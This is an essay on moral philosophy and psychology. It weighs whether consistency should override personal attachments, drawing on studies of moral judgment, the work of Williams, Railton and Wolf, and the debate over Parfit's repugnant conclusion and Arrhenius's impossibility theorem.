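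So far, these findings suggest that people usually don't abandon their judgment about a case when it clashes with a principle. This might reassure defenders of particular attachments, though only up to a point, since people can also keep a judgment for bad reasons.

In five studies reported by Medical Xpress (2010), David Pizarro and colleagues asked participants to judge moral dilemmas, including whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save others. The researchers named the man either Tyrone or Chip, expecting the names to suggest that he was black or white. Liberals were more likely to approve of sacrificing Chip, and conservatives of sacrificing Tyrone. Pizarro and colleagues concluded that people choose whichever principle best matches their first reaction to the person. The same participant might take a utilitarian view of sacrificing Chip but hold that Tyrone's rights are inviolable.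 When a principle clashed with their prejudice about a name, participants gave up the principle, so consistency would have been an improvement.

*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, such as the rule against killing. They became no more sensitive to consequences, and their general preference for acting or not acting did not change. These results do not fit well with Joshua Greene's dual-process model, which attributes utilitarian judgments to reflective reasoning and norm-based judgments to automatic emotion. The model is one example of how many psychologists have assumed that more reflection would favour broad principles over particular prohibitions.

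One possible explanation is that people think of norms first, because "that would be murder" is easier to come up with than an estimate of total welfare. If so, the result might not hold for people who read a utilitarian's carefully prepared arguments instead of coming up with their own reasons.

### Are philosophers any different?

Professional philosophers are the people most likely to seek reflective equilibrium deliberately, so it matters whether their judgments are steadier than other people's. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this with the trolley problem and a choice between public health programmes. In the trolley problem, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but only if one other person dies. In the public health problem, the same outcomes were worded either as lives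 saved or as deaths.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases and the wording of the options substantially affected the philosophers' answers, though neither should make a difference to what is right. The effects were no smaller among philosophers than among academics in other fields. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they knew these puzzles, already had a stable opinion or were experts on those issues.

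This raises a difficulty for Rawls's starting point, because philosophers answering a questionnaire about trolleys are about as calm, well informed and disinterested as he could ask for. If their judgments still depend on which case came first, any equilibrium built on them may too. In an earlier study, the same two researchers found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. The philosophers had apparently fitted their principles to judgments that a different order would have changed.

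However, these puzzles are famous because people feel pulled both ways. A philosopher who is unsure about trolley problems may still refuse to give up the judgment that betraying a friend is wrong.

Training might still change what people do with their judgments, even if it does not make those judgments more stable. Oktar and colleagues studied 137 students who took an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 who did not. At the start and end of the semester, both groups rated the same controversies, including eating meat, abortion and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, on a seven-point scale. They also rated how much each view rested on "deliberation/analysis" and on "intuition/emotion". The analysis covered the 12 controversies discussed in the course.

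On average, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points more, in either direction, than the other students' did. Compared with the control group, they also came to rely more on deliberation (by 0.58 points) and less on intuition (by 0.23), and became more confident (by 0.34). Relying less on intuition predicted a change of view, most strongly among students who had relied on it heavily to begin with. Relying more on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but did not predict a change of view.

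Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change moral views mainly by giving people reason to distrust their intuitions. If so, people could lose emotionally grounded commitments that no one has refuted. But the evidence is modest. Each one-point drop in reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points of additional change. This is a correlation, so some students may have changed their minds first and then described the new view as less intuitive. The questionnaire also combined intuition and emotion in a single item, although a hunch about the death penalty is different from love for a child. And half of the philosophy students spent part of their weekly discussions reflecting on how intuition can bias people, which made almost no measurable difference.

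The main result concerns the size of the changes, not their direction, so it also doesn't show whether the students' views became more consistent. The students may have moved towards a principle, or away from one they had taken for granted.

Together, the order effects and the course results suggest that philosophical training makes people more willing to set intuitions aside but doesn't make their remaining intuitions more reliable. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different people and different questions. Researchers could test it by giving professional philosophers the three options that Schoenegger and Grodeck gave the public. Philosophers who have defended a principle in print for twenty years may well behave differently from people who agreed to it five minutes ago, and these experiments don't show how.

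### Why would anyone keep the system instead?

Some people do keep the principle. Some committed utilitarians, for example, began with the usual intuitions about family and promises but no longer trust them. In *Why Do We Engage in Moral Simplification?* (2011), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, proposed that when many related intuitions fit a pattern and a few do not, people assume the exceptions are errors, discard them and generate replacements from the pattern.

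Dai uses area as an example of a principle rightly correcting people's judgments. People's guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with the mathematics, and someone who learns the formula will sensibly correct the guesses that do not. In ethics, a person who notices that "maximise welfare" explains why they oppose cruelty and favour hospitals may likewise treat their special concern for a friend as a mistake, and over time the concern itself may weaken.

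The hypothesis may also explain why thoughtful people end up with opposed moral systems. They may have started with different intuitions, or they may have started with the same ones but met the theories in a different order. Each person would then have accepted the first theory that fitted well enough and lost the intuitions that would have supported a rival. In the model, Marta similarly ended up with either impartial welfare or "put your own people first", depending on how a tie was randomly broken. In Dai's version, the result might depend on which book she read first as a student.

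Dai does not claim that the habit is always a mistake in ethics. A reader asked how anyone could know that it was, given how useful it is elsewhere. Dai replied that he was unsure, but found it suspicious that the habit leads some people to utilitarianism and others to egoism. He advised against doing anything irreversible until the matter is clearer. He thought adopting a moral system could be irreversible, because it can permanently change the intuitions a person would need to reconsider it.

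The same reader doubted that the intuitions that don't fit usually disappear. People often reclassify them, for instance as useful means to some other end or as leftovers from human evolution. Marta did something similar when she defended the violin lessons as a way of promoting everybody's good. A reclassified intuition can still guide someone, at least until the new explanation fails.

The most sceptical reply was that people profess simple systems without living by them. On this view, they keep their old, complicated motives and use the system to win arguments and find allies. This would explain why most adherents of simple theories lead fairly ordinary lives, even though following such a theory to its conclusions would demand very extreme behaviour. Dai answered that people's intuitions and actions do shift towards the system they adopt. The sceptic agreed but thought the shift was small,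 and that people sometimes change their professed morality to justify what they already wanted to do.

Pizarro's studies partly support the sceptic, since they show people picking principles to suit a reaction. So does research by Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust, who found that philosophers generally do not rate ethicists as better behaved than their other colleagues. But neither line of research covered people who had sincerely adopted a system, the group Dai had in mind. To test his hypothesis, researchers would need a record of such people's judgments from before they adopted the system and a measure of their conduct afterwards. Oktar and colleagues have a record of earlier judgments but did not ask about systems or conduct. Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment includes principles but lasts a single session.

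People may also be drawn to simple values for reasons that have little to do with correcting errors. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a European holiday with friends. The couple would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they were short of their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything that competed with it.

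As Nguyen defines it, *value capture* begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. They encounter an explicit and usually simplified version of a value in their surroundings, and it comes to dominate their reasoning without them adapting it to their own circumstances. Nguyen's main evidence is a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of American law school rankings. Before the rankings existed, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law and others in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them.

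Incentives explain part of this, since employers read the rankings too. But Nguyen notes that governments also became intensely interested in improving their position on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, although no concrete rewards depended on it. The committee behind the index had even called it a gross oversimplification. Nguyen thinks people accept ready-made values partly because working out their own is slow and painful. Clear values also give them feedback on how they are doing and are easy to justify to others.

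A moral principle can offer some of the same advantages. If Marta tells her colleague that she chooses as she does because "everyone counts equally", he will understand at once, whereas an honest account of what she owes her daughter might take an evening and still sound like an excuse. Nguyen concentrates on institutional metrics and leaves other forms of value capture for later investigation, so applying the argument to moral principles extends it. The extension would cover only people who adopt a principle without adapting it. Someone who learns utilitarianism from a book and then spends years working out what it means for their own life has not been captured in Nguyen's sense, even if they lose something in the process.

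Nguyen also describes a form of capture in which people's stated values stay the same but the way they apply them changes. Sceptics about professed systems would be likely to miss it for that reason. Suppose Marta's office introduces a points score for need, based on overcrowding and time on the waiting list. If she treats the score as a rough guide and overrules it when a family's situation is plainly worse than their points suggest, she is still using her own judgment. But after a few years she may have stopped looking beyond the points. She would still say, sincerely, that she houses people according to need, and a questionnaire about her principles would show no change.

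## Why are love, loyalty and personal commitment hard to fit into a system?

If Marta stops looking beyond the points score, her commitment to housing people by need becomes *hollow*, meaning that she still claims to hold it but it no longer motivates her. People can also damage a commitment by *rejecting* it, as Marta does if she stops the violin lessons, or by *re-justifying* it, which means keeping it but now basing it on a principle. Often the principle is that some partiality towards friends and family raises total welfare.

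Wolf (1982) makes a similar division in *Moral Saints*, arguing that the ordinary desires of anyone who aimed at moral perfection would be "removed, suppressed, or subsumed". Removing a desire is much like rejecting a commitment, and subsuming it is much like re-justifying one. Suppressing a desire is almost the opposite of hollowness, because the person still feels it but never acts on it.

An example in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) suggests that re-justifying a commitment can do harm even if the person goes on doing the same things. Lisa thanks her oldest friend, Helen, for helping her through a long depression. Helen replies that it was the least she could do after all Lisa had done for her, and that they had once agreed to stick together. Railton would not be surprised if Lisa found this chilling.

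Suppose Helen had instead appealed to welfare, saying that people are best placed to help those they know well and that the world is happier when friends look after each other. This may be true, and Helen has done everything a friend could do. But Lisa now matters only as someone Helen was well placed to help. If Helen could have done slightly more good for another acquaintance, the same reasoning would have favoured that person. Lisa presumably hoped that she mattered to Helen whatever the comparison showed. If Helen does love her, and was only explaining why friendship is good in general, Lisa has lost nothing. Finding a new reason for a commitment is therefore a loss if it replaces the old reason, but may be harmless if the person still acts on the old one too.

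*Emotionally grounded commitments*, which rest on attachment or feeling rather than principle, seem especially easy to replace in this way. Helen is attached to Lisa herself, whereas a principle applies to anyone with the right features. A commitment to one person also tends to have few connections with the rest of someone's values, which is roughly why Marta, in the computer model, lost her loyalty to a dead friend. If someone asks Helen for her reason, "she's my friend" can sound like a refusal to give one. She can stick to that answer and look prejudiced, or offer a more general reason and perhaps come to believe it.

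### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this worry in 1976. He imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might point out that morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations. Williams said that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough to move him.

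Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, argues that people who have to work out from a principle that they have a reason to act lack an ability that other people have. Buss compares them to someone who cannot see that one line is longer than another and has to measure both. Measuring quickly does not make up for being unable to see the difference. Buss also compares them to people with Capgras syndrome, who can see that someone has all of a loved one's features but do not recognise them as the person they love. Buss accepts that sensible people sometimes question their reactions and look for a principled defence of them, but thinks they rarely need one to find out what to do.

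The rescue example suits Williams's argument because the man has no time to think and no doubt about what his wife needs. Railton points out that strong affection can blind people to what someone needs or deserves. A husband may be overprotective, a friend may indulge a destructive habit and a parent may favour one child. In these cases an extra thought would be welcome and part of caring about the person.

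Harry Frankfurt went further than Williams. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he suggested that the right number of thoughts for the husband is zero, because he should see his wife in the water and jump. On Frankfurt's account, loving someone makes that person important to us, whether or not we first judged them to be valuable. Love can also make some actions, such as abandoning a child, unthinkable. If so, Marta's colleague is mistaken to ask which principle justifies her devotion to her daughter, because her reasons start from her love. But this describes how love works for the person who loves. A loyal member of a crime family might also find betrayal unthinkable, and that would not make betrayal wrong.

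Lisa Tessman applies Frankfurt's idea to reflective equilibrium, in response to Margaret Urban Walker's feminist version of the method. Walker's version includes "transparency testing", which is meant to weed out intuitions that a harmful ideology has shaped. Tessman objects that people can grasp some moral requirements, such as those of love, only intuitively, and should not have to affirm them from the standpoint of their other values. Parents who seriously consider sacrificing their child for some other value have already failed the child, whatever they decide. If Tessman is right, the test damages the commitments it is supposed to assess. Tessman cites Philip Tetlock's psychological research on "sacred values", which people think it wrong even to consider trading away.

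Tessman acknowledges that relying on intuition carries risks, and an example in Buss's paper shows how serious they are. For centuries, people in China who wanted to be good parents bound their daughters' feet. Many may have felt that love required it, and somebody had to question that feeling. But a parent could question whether love required footbinding without asking whether their daughter should have a special place in their life. Marta can likewise ask whether the violin lessons are good for her daughter. Tessman's argument protects an attachment more than it protects any belief about what the attachment requires, and Marta's colleague is asking about the attachment.

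### Integrity and moral saints

Williams had already argued in 1973 that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could get a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would probably tell him to accept, because on the utilitarian view he is as responsible for harm he fails to prevent as for harm he causes. Williams thought this treated the convictions on which George had built his life as one more item in a calculation, which could require him to act against them while he still held them.

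Railton replies that how much such a morality disrupts people's lives depends on the state of the world. Most people will do more good by carrying on with their lives than by rushing to help, for example, if there is a good public system of disaster relief. He also warns against protecting whatever projects people have, since women's demands for equality disrupted the projects of many men. This is a good reason to keep people's central projects open to criticism. But Railton's reply does less to address George's case, because George has no unfair privilege to defend and has to decide before the world improves.

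Wolf's argument concerns people who always do what is morally best, whether out of love or out of duty. The "Loving Saint" finds happiness in the happiness of others and readily gives up a fishing trip or a stereo. Wolf thinks this should make us wonder how little he loves these things. The "Rational Saint" still wants them but denies himself. A utilitarian can allow some time for hobbies because they make people happier, but values them only as a contribution to the general happiness. Someone who loves roses for their beauty may not want to exchange them for something that produces slightly more happiness. Wolf thinks that passions held on the utilitarian's terms are weak and peculiar. Kantians who value everything out of respect for the moral law have a similar problem, since few people would hope that this is why a father does things for his son.

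Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints don't fit Wolf's portrait. St Francis was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by being very truthful instead of very nice, and saints are more often joyful than melancholy. This is a fair objection, since Wolf derives her portrait from a definition and not from any saint's life. But it doesn't settle what happens to someone's love of roses when they value roses only for their contribution to general happiness.

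Wolf claims that moral perfection is a poor ideal for a person, and that people need no moral permission to love other things. She does not conclude that utilitarianism or Kantianism is false. This view helps the rose-grower more than it helps Marta, who thinks she *owes* her daughter something, so her conflict is between two moral demands.

### The regret that remains

In *Ethical consistency* (1965), Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. When people discover that one of two conflicting beliefs is false, they stop believing it. But someone who has to choose between two desires may still regret not getting the other thing. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire. He discussed Agamemnon, who had to either sacrifice his daughter or abandon the Greek expedition to Troy. Even if one choice was better, Agamemnon had reason to regret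 what he did, because the demand he failed to meet still applied.

This appears to produce a contradiction. Suppose Agamemnon ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. Under a rule called *agglomeration*, he ought to do both because he ought to do each. But under another rule, "ought implies can", it is false that he ought to do both, because doing both is impossible. Williams avoids the contradiction by giving up agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks this is too crude, since someone who ought to post a letter and ought to phone a friend usually ought to do both. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can", so that it does not generate impossible duties.

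Under either solution, people don't contradict themselves by holding two commitments that sometimes clash. Sayre-McCord's promise-keeper, who has made two promises and can keep only one, would be unlucky but not inconsistent. So if Marta gives up a loyalty because it occasionally conflicts with fairness, she does so because she wants a system that always gives a single answer, not because consistency requires it.

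It is less clear whether regret shows that the losing requirement still applies. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, distinguishes outweighing a consideration from cancelling it. If you miss lunch with a friend to help at a road accident, the need to help outweighs your promise, but if your friend releases you from the promise, it is cancelled. Regret makes more sense in the first case, and a systematic theory could allow for that. Fives (2024) adds that even if obligations do conflict, Williams needs a further argument to explain why anyone should feel regret about a defeated reason. Williams described a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible, but he has broken no requirement, so regret alone cannot prove that someone has broken one.

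Buss offers something like the missing step. In her example, the only way to save a small child's life is to insult her, lock her in a dark room and ignore her pleas for help. Someone committed to kindness should do it, but Buss argues that they would still be violating a requirement they accept. They could remove the conflict by calling this treatment kind. But if any behaviour could count as kind when there was enough reason for it, the ideal of kindness would have no content. Opponents can reply that the person has done nothing wrong and that feeling otherwise is a commendable mistake. Buss doesn't refute them, but her example shows how people can lose a commitment by repeatedly redefining it. The computer model doesn't represent this kind of regret. Once Marta reverses her view about the parent, the only trace of her earlier view is a small deduction for faithfulness.

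### Would people report their own brother?

Lee and Holyoak (2019) studied conflicts between loyalty and public duty in *But he's my brother*. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine witnessing an apparent crime, such as a street attack or a hit-and-run, and to say whether they would report the man responsible to the police. Some participants imagined that the man was a stranger, and others that he was their brother.

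In the first experiment, with 169 people, the facts were unclear, and the man might have been acting in self-defence. Participants were less convinced of a brother's guilt than a stranger's (an average of 2.83 against 4.19 on a six-point scale). They also judged the brother's behaviour less unethical and were less willing to report him (2.57 against 4.41). Lee and Holyoak interpret this as a coherence shift, in which participants' view of the facts came to fit with protecting him. They also note that people may reasonably expect better behaviour from a brother whose character they know.

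In the second experiment, 327 people learned that the man was definitely guilty. They now considered a brother's behaviour as unethical as a stranger's, but were still less willing to report a brother (3.44) than a stranger (4.93). The more unethical they thought a stranger's act was, the more willing they were to report him (a correlation of 0.56), but for a brother the correlation was only 0.18. They also found the decision harder when it involved a brother, especially if the crime was serious. A third experiment with 341 people had largely the same results.

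So pressure towards coherence can favour an attachment, at least when the facts allow it. When they don't, many people seem to put up with the conflict. However, an average of 3.44 is between "guess not" and "guess so", which is far from finding betrayal unthinkable. Participants who were closer to their real siblings were no less willing to report the imaginary brother, so the experiments may have measured a sense of family duty more than love. Each participant judged either a brother or a stranger, so nobody had to explain why they would treat the two differently, as Marta's colleague asks her to.

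### Can a system make room for attachment?

The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought a moral system could accommodate these commitments. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles and trained feelings, including loyalty to their families. At the critical level, they use impartial utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles and feelings to have. Hare argued that children would be worse looked after if mothers cared equally about every child, because their sense of responsibility would be too diluted to have much force. On this view, the rescuer can save his wife without stopping to justify it, because critical reasoning already supports his instinct. Williams doubted that people could keep the levels apart, since the husband who approves of his love because it is useful must also feel that love.

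In Railton's version, which does not assign people two levels of thinking, a "sophisticated consequentialist" wants to lead the life that does the most good but doesn't assume that calculating is the way to do it. Railton compares this to a tennis player who is obsessed with winning and plays better once he learns to love the game. The player's love of the game is real, even though he would have given up trying to develop it if his results had got worse.

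In Railton's main example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, because she seems depressed. He knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may still have the right character. If he were the kind of person who stayed at home and gave the money to Oxfam, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become more cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

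This largely answers the complaint about one thought too many, since Juan travels for Linda's sake. But he would also try to live differently if he decided that his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton replies that nearly all commitments are conditional, including commitments to people for their own sake. That is true, but it matters what the condition is. Linda could probably accept that Juan's devotion might end if she became cruel. She might mind more if he would try to become less devoted whenever he learned that this would do more good.

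Another reply, which *The Alienation Objection* calls the subsumption strategy, is that a utilitarian's concern for welfare can include direct concern for particular people. Helen would then care about Lisa herself, not about a total that includes Lisa's welfare. This removes the extra thought, but Lisa gets only the concern a stranger would get unless Helen also has some special concern for her as a friend.

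A system could include partiality from the start instead of deriving it from welfare. "Everyone should put their own family first" is as general as any utilitarian principle. Samuel Scheffler proposed a weaker version, in which people are always permitted to do the most good but not always obliged to. This would allow Marta to pay for the lessons, but it would not explain why she feels she owes them to her daughter. The family-first principle would explain that, but it needs an exception to stop her from moving her cousin up the housing list. Neither principle helps a husband who has to consult it before he can see a reason to save his wife, since the principle in Williams's example already favoured wives.

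The objections about integrity and moral saints apply mainly to systems that require people to do as much impartial good as possible, and allowing partiality can answer much of this criticism. The objections from Williams's rescuer and from Tessman also apply to systems that allow partiality, if people must use them to justify an attachment before acting on it. These arguments show that even a system that allows partiality is a poor substitute for feeling as a motive. They don't show that feeling is incompatible with every system, because a person can love a friend and also accept a general theory of why friendship matters.

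Wolf doubts that any theory could settle how much weight morality should have in a life, even one that distinguished people's roles as professionals, citizens and friends. It is also not obvious that people need such a theory. *Climbing Which Mountain?* (Chappell, 2012) discusses an argument by the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who asked how we are to systematise human activities if universal happiness is not their common end. Derek Parfit replied that Sidgwick should not have assumed that we are to systematise them at all. Marta could give her colleague the same reply and keep both of her commitments. But the official who houses a cousin first could give it too, so Marta's refusal to systematise is only as defensible as the feelings it protects. Some philosophers argue that emotional intuitions are too unreliable to deserve protection.

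## Does consistency force us to accept the repugnant conclusion?

The best-known argument for overriding an intuition of this kind comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In 1984 Derek Parfit considered the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. He named this claim the *repugnant conclusion* and wanted to avoid it, but he had also found an argument for it from premises nearly everyone accepts. Some philosophers now think the conclusion is true and the feeling of repugnance is a mistake.

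In the argument, numbers represent *welfare*, or how well a life goes for the person living it. At zero, it makes no difference to the person whether they go on living. A life slightly above zero is barely worth living.

### From a thousand people to 65 million

Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 100. We could raise them all to 101 and also create another 1,000 people with decent lives at 40. Nobody loses anything, and the newcomers have lives worth living. We could then redistribute welfare so that all 2,000 people were at 75, which would make them more equal and raise both the total and the average, which had been 70.5. If both changes are improvements, 2,000 people at 75 are better than 1,000 at 100.

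We can repeat these steps using the same proportions. In each round, the existing people gain 1%, an equal number of newcomers arrive at 40% of the existing people's level before that round, and everyone then moves to 75% of that earlier level.

| Rounds completed | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 75 | 150,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 56.3 | 225,000 |
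| 4 | 16,000 | 31.6 | 506,000 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 10.0 | 2.6 million |
| 16 | 65.5 million | 1.0 | 65.7 million |

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) states the three premises such an argument needs. The *benign addition principle* holds that an outcome is better if everyone who already exists gains and the only other difference is some extra people with worthwhile lives. *Non-anti-egalitarianism* holds that of two outcomes with the same people, the one with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and more equality is better. *Transitivity* holds that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. All three concern only the value an outcome has because of people's welfare, not the value it has because of things like justice or knowledge.

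Huemer needs only one round to reach the repugnant conclusion. He starts with a million people at welfare level 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all 100 million at 3. Using sixteen rounds makes each step look more modest but doesn't change the logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out Parfit's original version, in which new people are added and the existing people gain nothing. Parfit thought the larger population might then be neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor equally good. Huemer gives the existing people a small benefit to prevent this reply. Philosophers disagree about whether the welfare of people who exist in only one of the outcomes should count. The existing people's gain makes the larger population better even if the newcomers' welfare doesn't count. If it does count, it is a further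 reason, since the newcomers would rather live at welfare level 1 than not live at all.

### Which commitment has to go?

Anyone who accepts the three premises and rejects the repugnant conclusion is inconsistent. They can remove the contradiction by giving up any one of the premises or by accepting the conclusion.

Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of the three premises. The chance that at least one is false is then no more than 30%, so they should be at least 70% sure of the repugnant conclusion. Someone else may be 95% sure that the conclusion is false. By the same argument, this person should think that at least one premise is probably false, and they can be no more than about 68% sure of at least one of them. Both people are consistent. To accept the repugnant conclusion because of the argument, a person also has to trust the premises more than the intuition that the conclusion is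 false.

Huemer bases that judgment on five tests. He asks whether an intuition conflicts with other firm and widely shared ones, whether some bias could explain it, and whether several independent arguments count against it. He also asks whether it is "bare", with little support from other intuitions or from theory, and whether the opposite view has a natural theoretical explanation. He thinks the intuition against the repugnant conclusion does badly on all five. The opposite view, for example, has a very simple explanation, which is that the outcome with the most total welfare is best.

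The last two tests go beyond consistency, because they favour commitments that fit into a system. The intuition that a vast, drab population is worse than a small, flourishing one is fairly isolated, like Marta's loyalty to her dead friend in the computer model. Whether this makes it suspect depends on whether we expect the truth about value to be simple, and the derivation doesn't show whether we should.

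### Arrhenius's theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that make it hard to restore consistency by weakening the premises slightly. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) assumes that a good theory must avoid the *very repugnant conclusion*, but not that it must avoid the ordinary one. The very repugnant conclusion is worse. It says that a population of excellent lives can be worse than one made up of any number of terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living. People who accept the ordinary conclusion might still reject this one because they think suffering matters more than happiness.

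The theorem says that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and the members of one are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better. |
| General non-extreme priority | Lifting enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person, however badly off. |
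| Non-elitism | Helping enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to one better-off person, if they all end up at the same level. |
| Weak non-sadism | There is some group of miserable people such that adding any number of people with worthwhile lives is at least as good as adding that group. |
| Weak quality addition | Whatever population already exists, there are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of lives barely worth living. |

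Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, fails the last condition. If 100,000 people with a welfare of −100 each joined the 65.5 million people at the end of the sixteen rounds, total welfare would still be more than 500 times that of the original thousand.

*Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes the conditions in such theorems as ones that everyone seems to accept, but the philosopher Simon Knutsson does not accept them. Most of the theorems assume that making happy people happier can compensate for someone else's suffering. General non-extreme priority, for example, assumes this when the person who loses is already miserable. Knutsson considers such trade-offs immoral, so the theorems are no obstacle to his view. Few people would refuse all such trade-offs, but his objection shows that even weak conditions contain moral commitments.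 The theorem proves that the five conditions conflict, but readers still have to decide which one to reject.

### What the ways out cost

The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes that theories avoiding the repugnant conclusion often have other implications that are hard to accept. These implications differ from theory to theory, and a person's choice among them reveals a good deal about what they value.

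The *average view* ranks populations by average welfare. It rejects the first step of the derivation because adding 1,000 people at 40 lowers the average from 100 to 70.5, even though everyone who already existed is better off. But the average view also implies that adding one person in misery can be better than adding several people with decent lives, which philosophers call the *sadistic conclusion*. Adding one person at −100 to the original population lowers the average to 99.8, while adding five people at 40 lowers it to 99.7.

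On a *critical-level view*, adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a threshold set higher than zero. With a threshold of 10, the first five rounds of the derivation count as improvements, but the addition in the sixth does not, because the newcomers would be at about 9.5. Huemer cites the philosopher John Broome's argument that lives below the threshold should then count as making the world worse. A million people in torment at −100 would be a total of 110 million points below the threshold, while thirteen million people at 1 would be 117 million points below it. So on this view the thirteen million, whose lives are worth living, are a worse population than the million in torment.

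Some economists and philosophers have tried to combine the total and average views in *variable-value* theories, on which each extra life adds less value the more people there are. Huemer objects that the value of having a child would then depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2021) adds plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. It finds that these theories still imply conclusions that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects total utilitarianism because of the repugnant conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) presents a class of rules that avoid both conclusions and keep the standard axioms of population economics. However, Huemer's three premises entail the repugnant conclusion, so any rule that avoids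 it must violate at least one of them.

A *lexical* view holds that no quantity of some lesser goods can make up for losing a greater one. Suppose that lives above 50 have this priority over lives below it. The derivation then fails at the redistribution in the third round, which moves 4,000 people at 56.8 and 4,000 at 22.5 to 42.2. This leaves nobody above the threshold, so it is a loss on the lexical view, even though the result is more equal and has a higher total. The view also implies that one life just above 50 is worth more than any number of lives just below it.

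Parfit defended something similar, which he called perfectionism. He suggested that a change that brings great benefits could still be for the worse if it meant losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. But he admitted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and other composers only slightly inferior to Haydn, so it is hard to see why one small step down should be a loss that no benefit could make up for. Rendall argues that ranking good lives lexically above mediocre ones does not solve the mere addition paradox anyway.

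Another possibility is that some populations are neither better than others, nor worse, nor equally good. This has some appeal, since people who are dissatisfied with both a huge population of lives barely worth living and a small population of excellent lives may feel that there is no fact about which is better. But Arrhenius's theorem doesn't assume that every pair of populations can be compared, so leaving gaps in the ranking is not enough to satisfy all his conditions. Where a condition requires one population to be at least as good as another, an incomplete ranking may leave the two unranked. This avoids the opposite verdict, but it still doesn't meet the condition, and it gives no guidance in that case.

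Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity. Without it, every step of the derivation could be an improvement and the final population could still be worse than the first. Huemer replies with a *money pump*. Someone who prefers the mixed population to the original, the equal population to the mixed one, and the original to the equal one would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they began, with less money. Critics question whether it is always rational to choose the better of two options, but Huemer thinks their only reason to doubt this is their doubt about transitivity.

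He has a second argument that doesn't involve money. Suppose that A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A, and that the value of each doesn't depend on which of the others you have. Having A and C should be better than having B and D, since A is better than B and C is better than D. But having B and D should also be better than having A and C, since B is better than C and D is better than A. Having A and C would then be both better and worse than having B and D.

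The philosopher Jan Narveson reaches a similar pattern from the principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The final population is not better than the first for anyone, because the original people lose and the others would have had no welfare in the first outcome. Many people find this principle attractive because it ties ethics to particular people, but it also implies that creating ten billion people in constant agony would be an improvement if it slightly benefited those already alive.

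### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks each of these consequences is harder to accept than the repugnant conclusion, which Torbjörn Tännsjö also accepts. They need to explain why it seems so wrong. Huemer suggests that when people compare the two populations, they imagine living in each and prefer the one where they would be happier, which ignores how many people get to live at all. Tännsjö proposes a fairer comparison, between a small chance of living in the happier population, and otherwise never existing, and the certainty of living in the larger one. In the derivation above, this means comparing a 1 in 65,536 chance of a life at 100 with a guaranteed life at 1.

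People are also bad at imagining large numbers and at adding up small quantities. Huemer gives the example of a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Folded in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, people may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life. Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg have suggested that most privileged people in rich countries have lives barely worth living. If so, people in the huge population might live much as those privileged people do.

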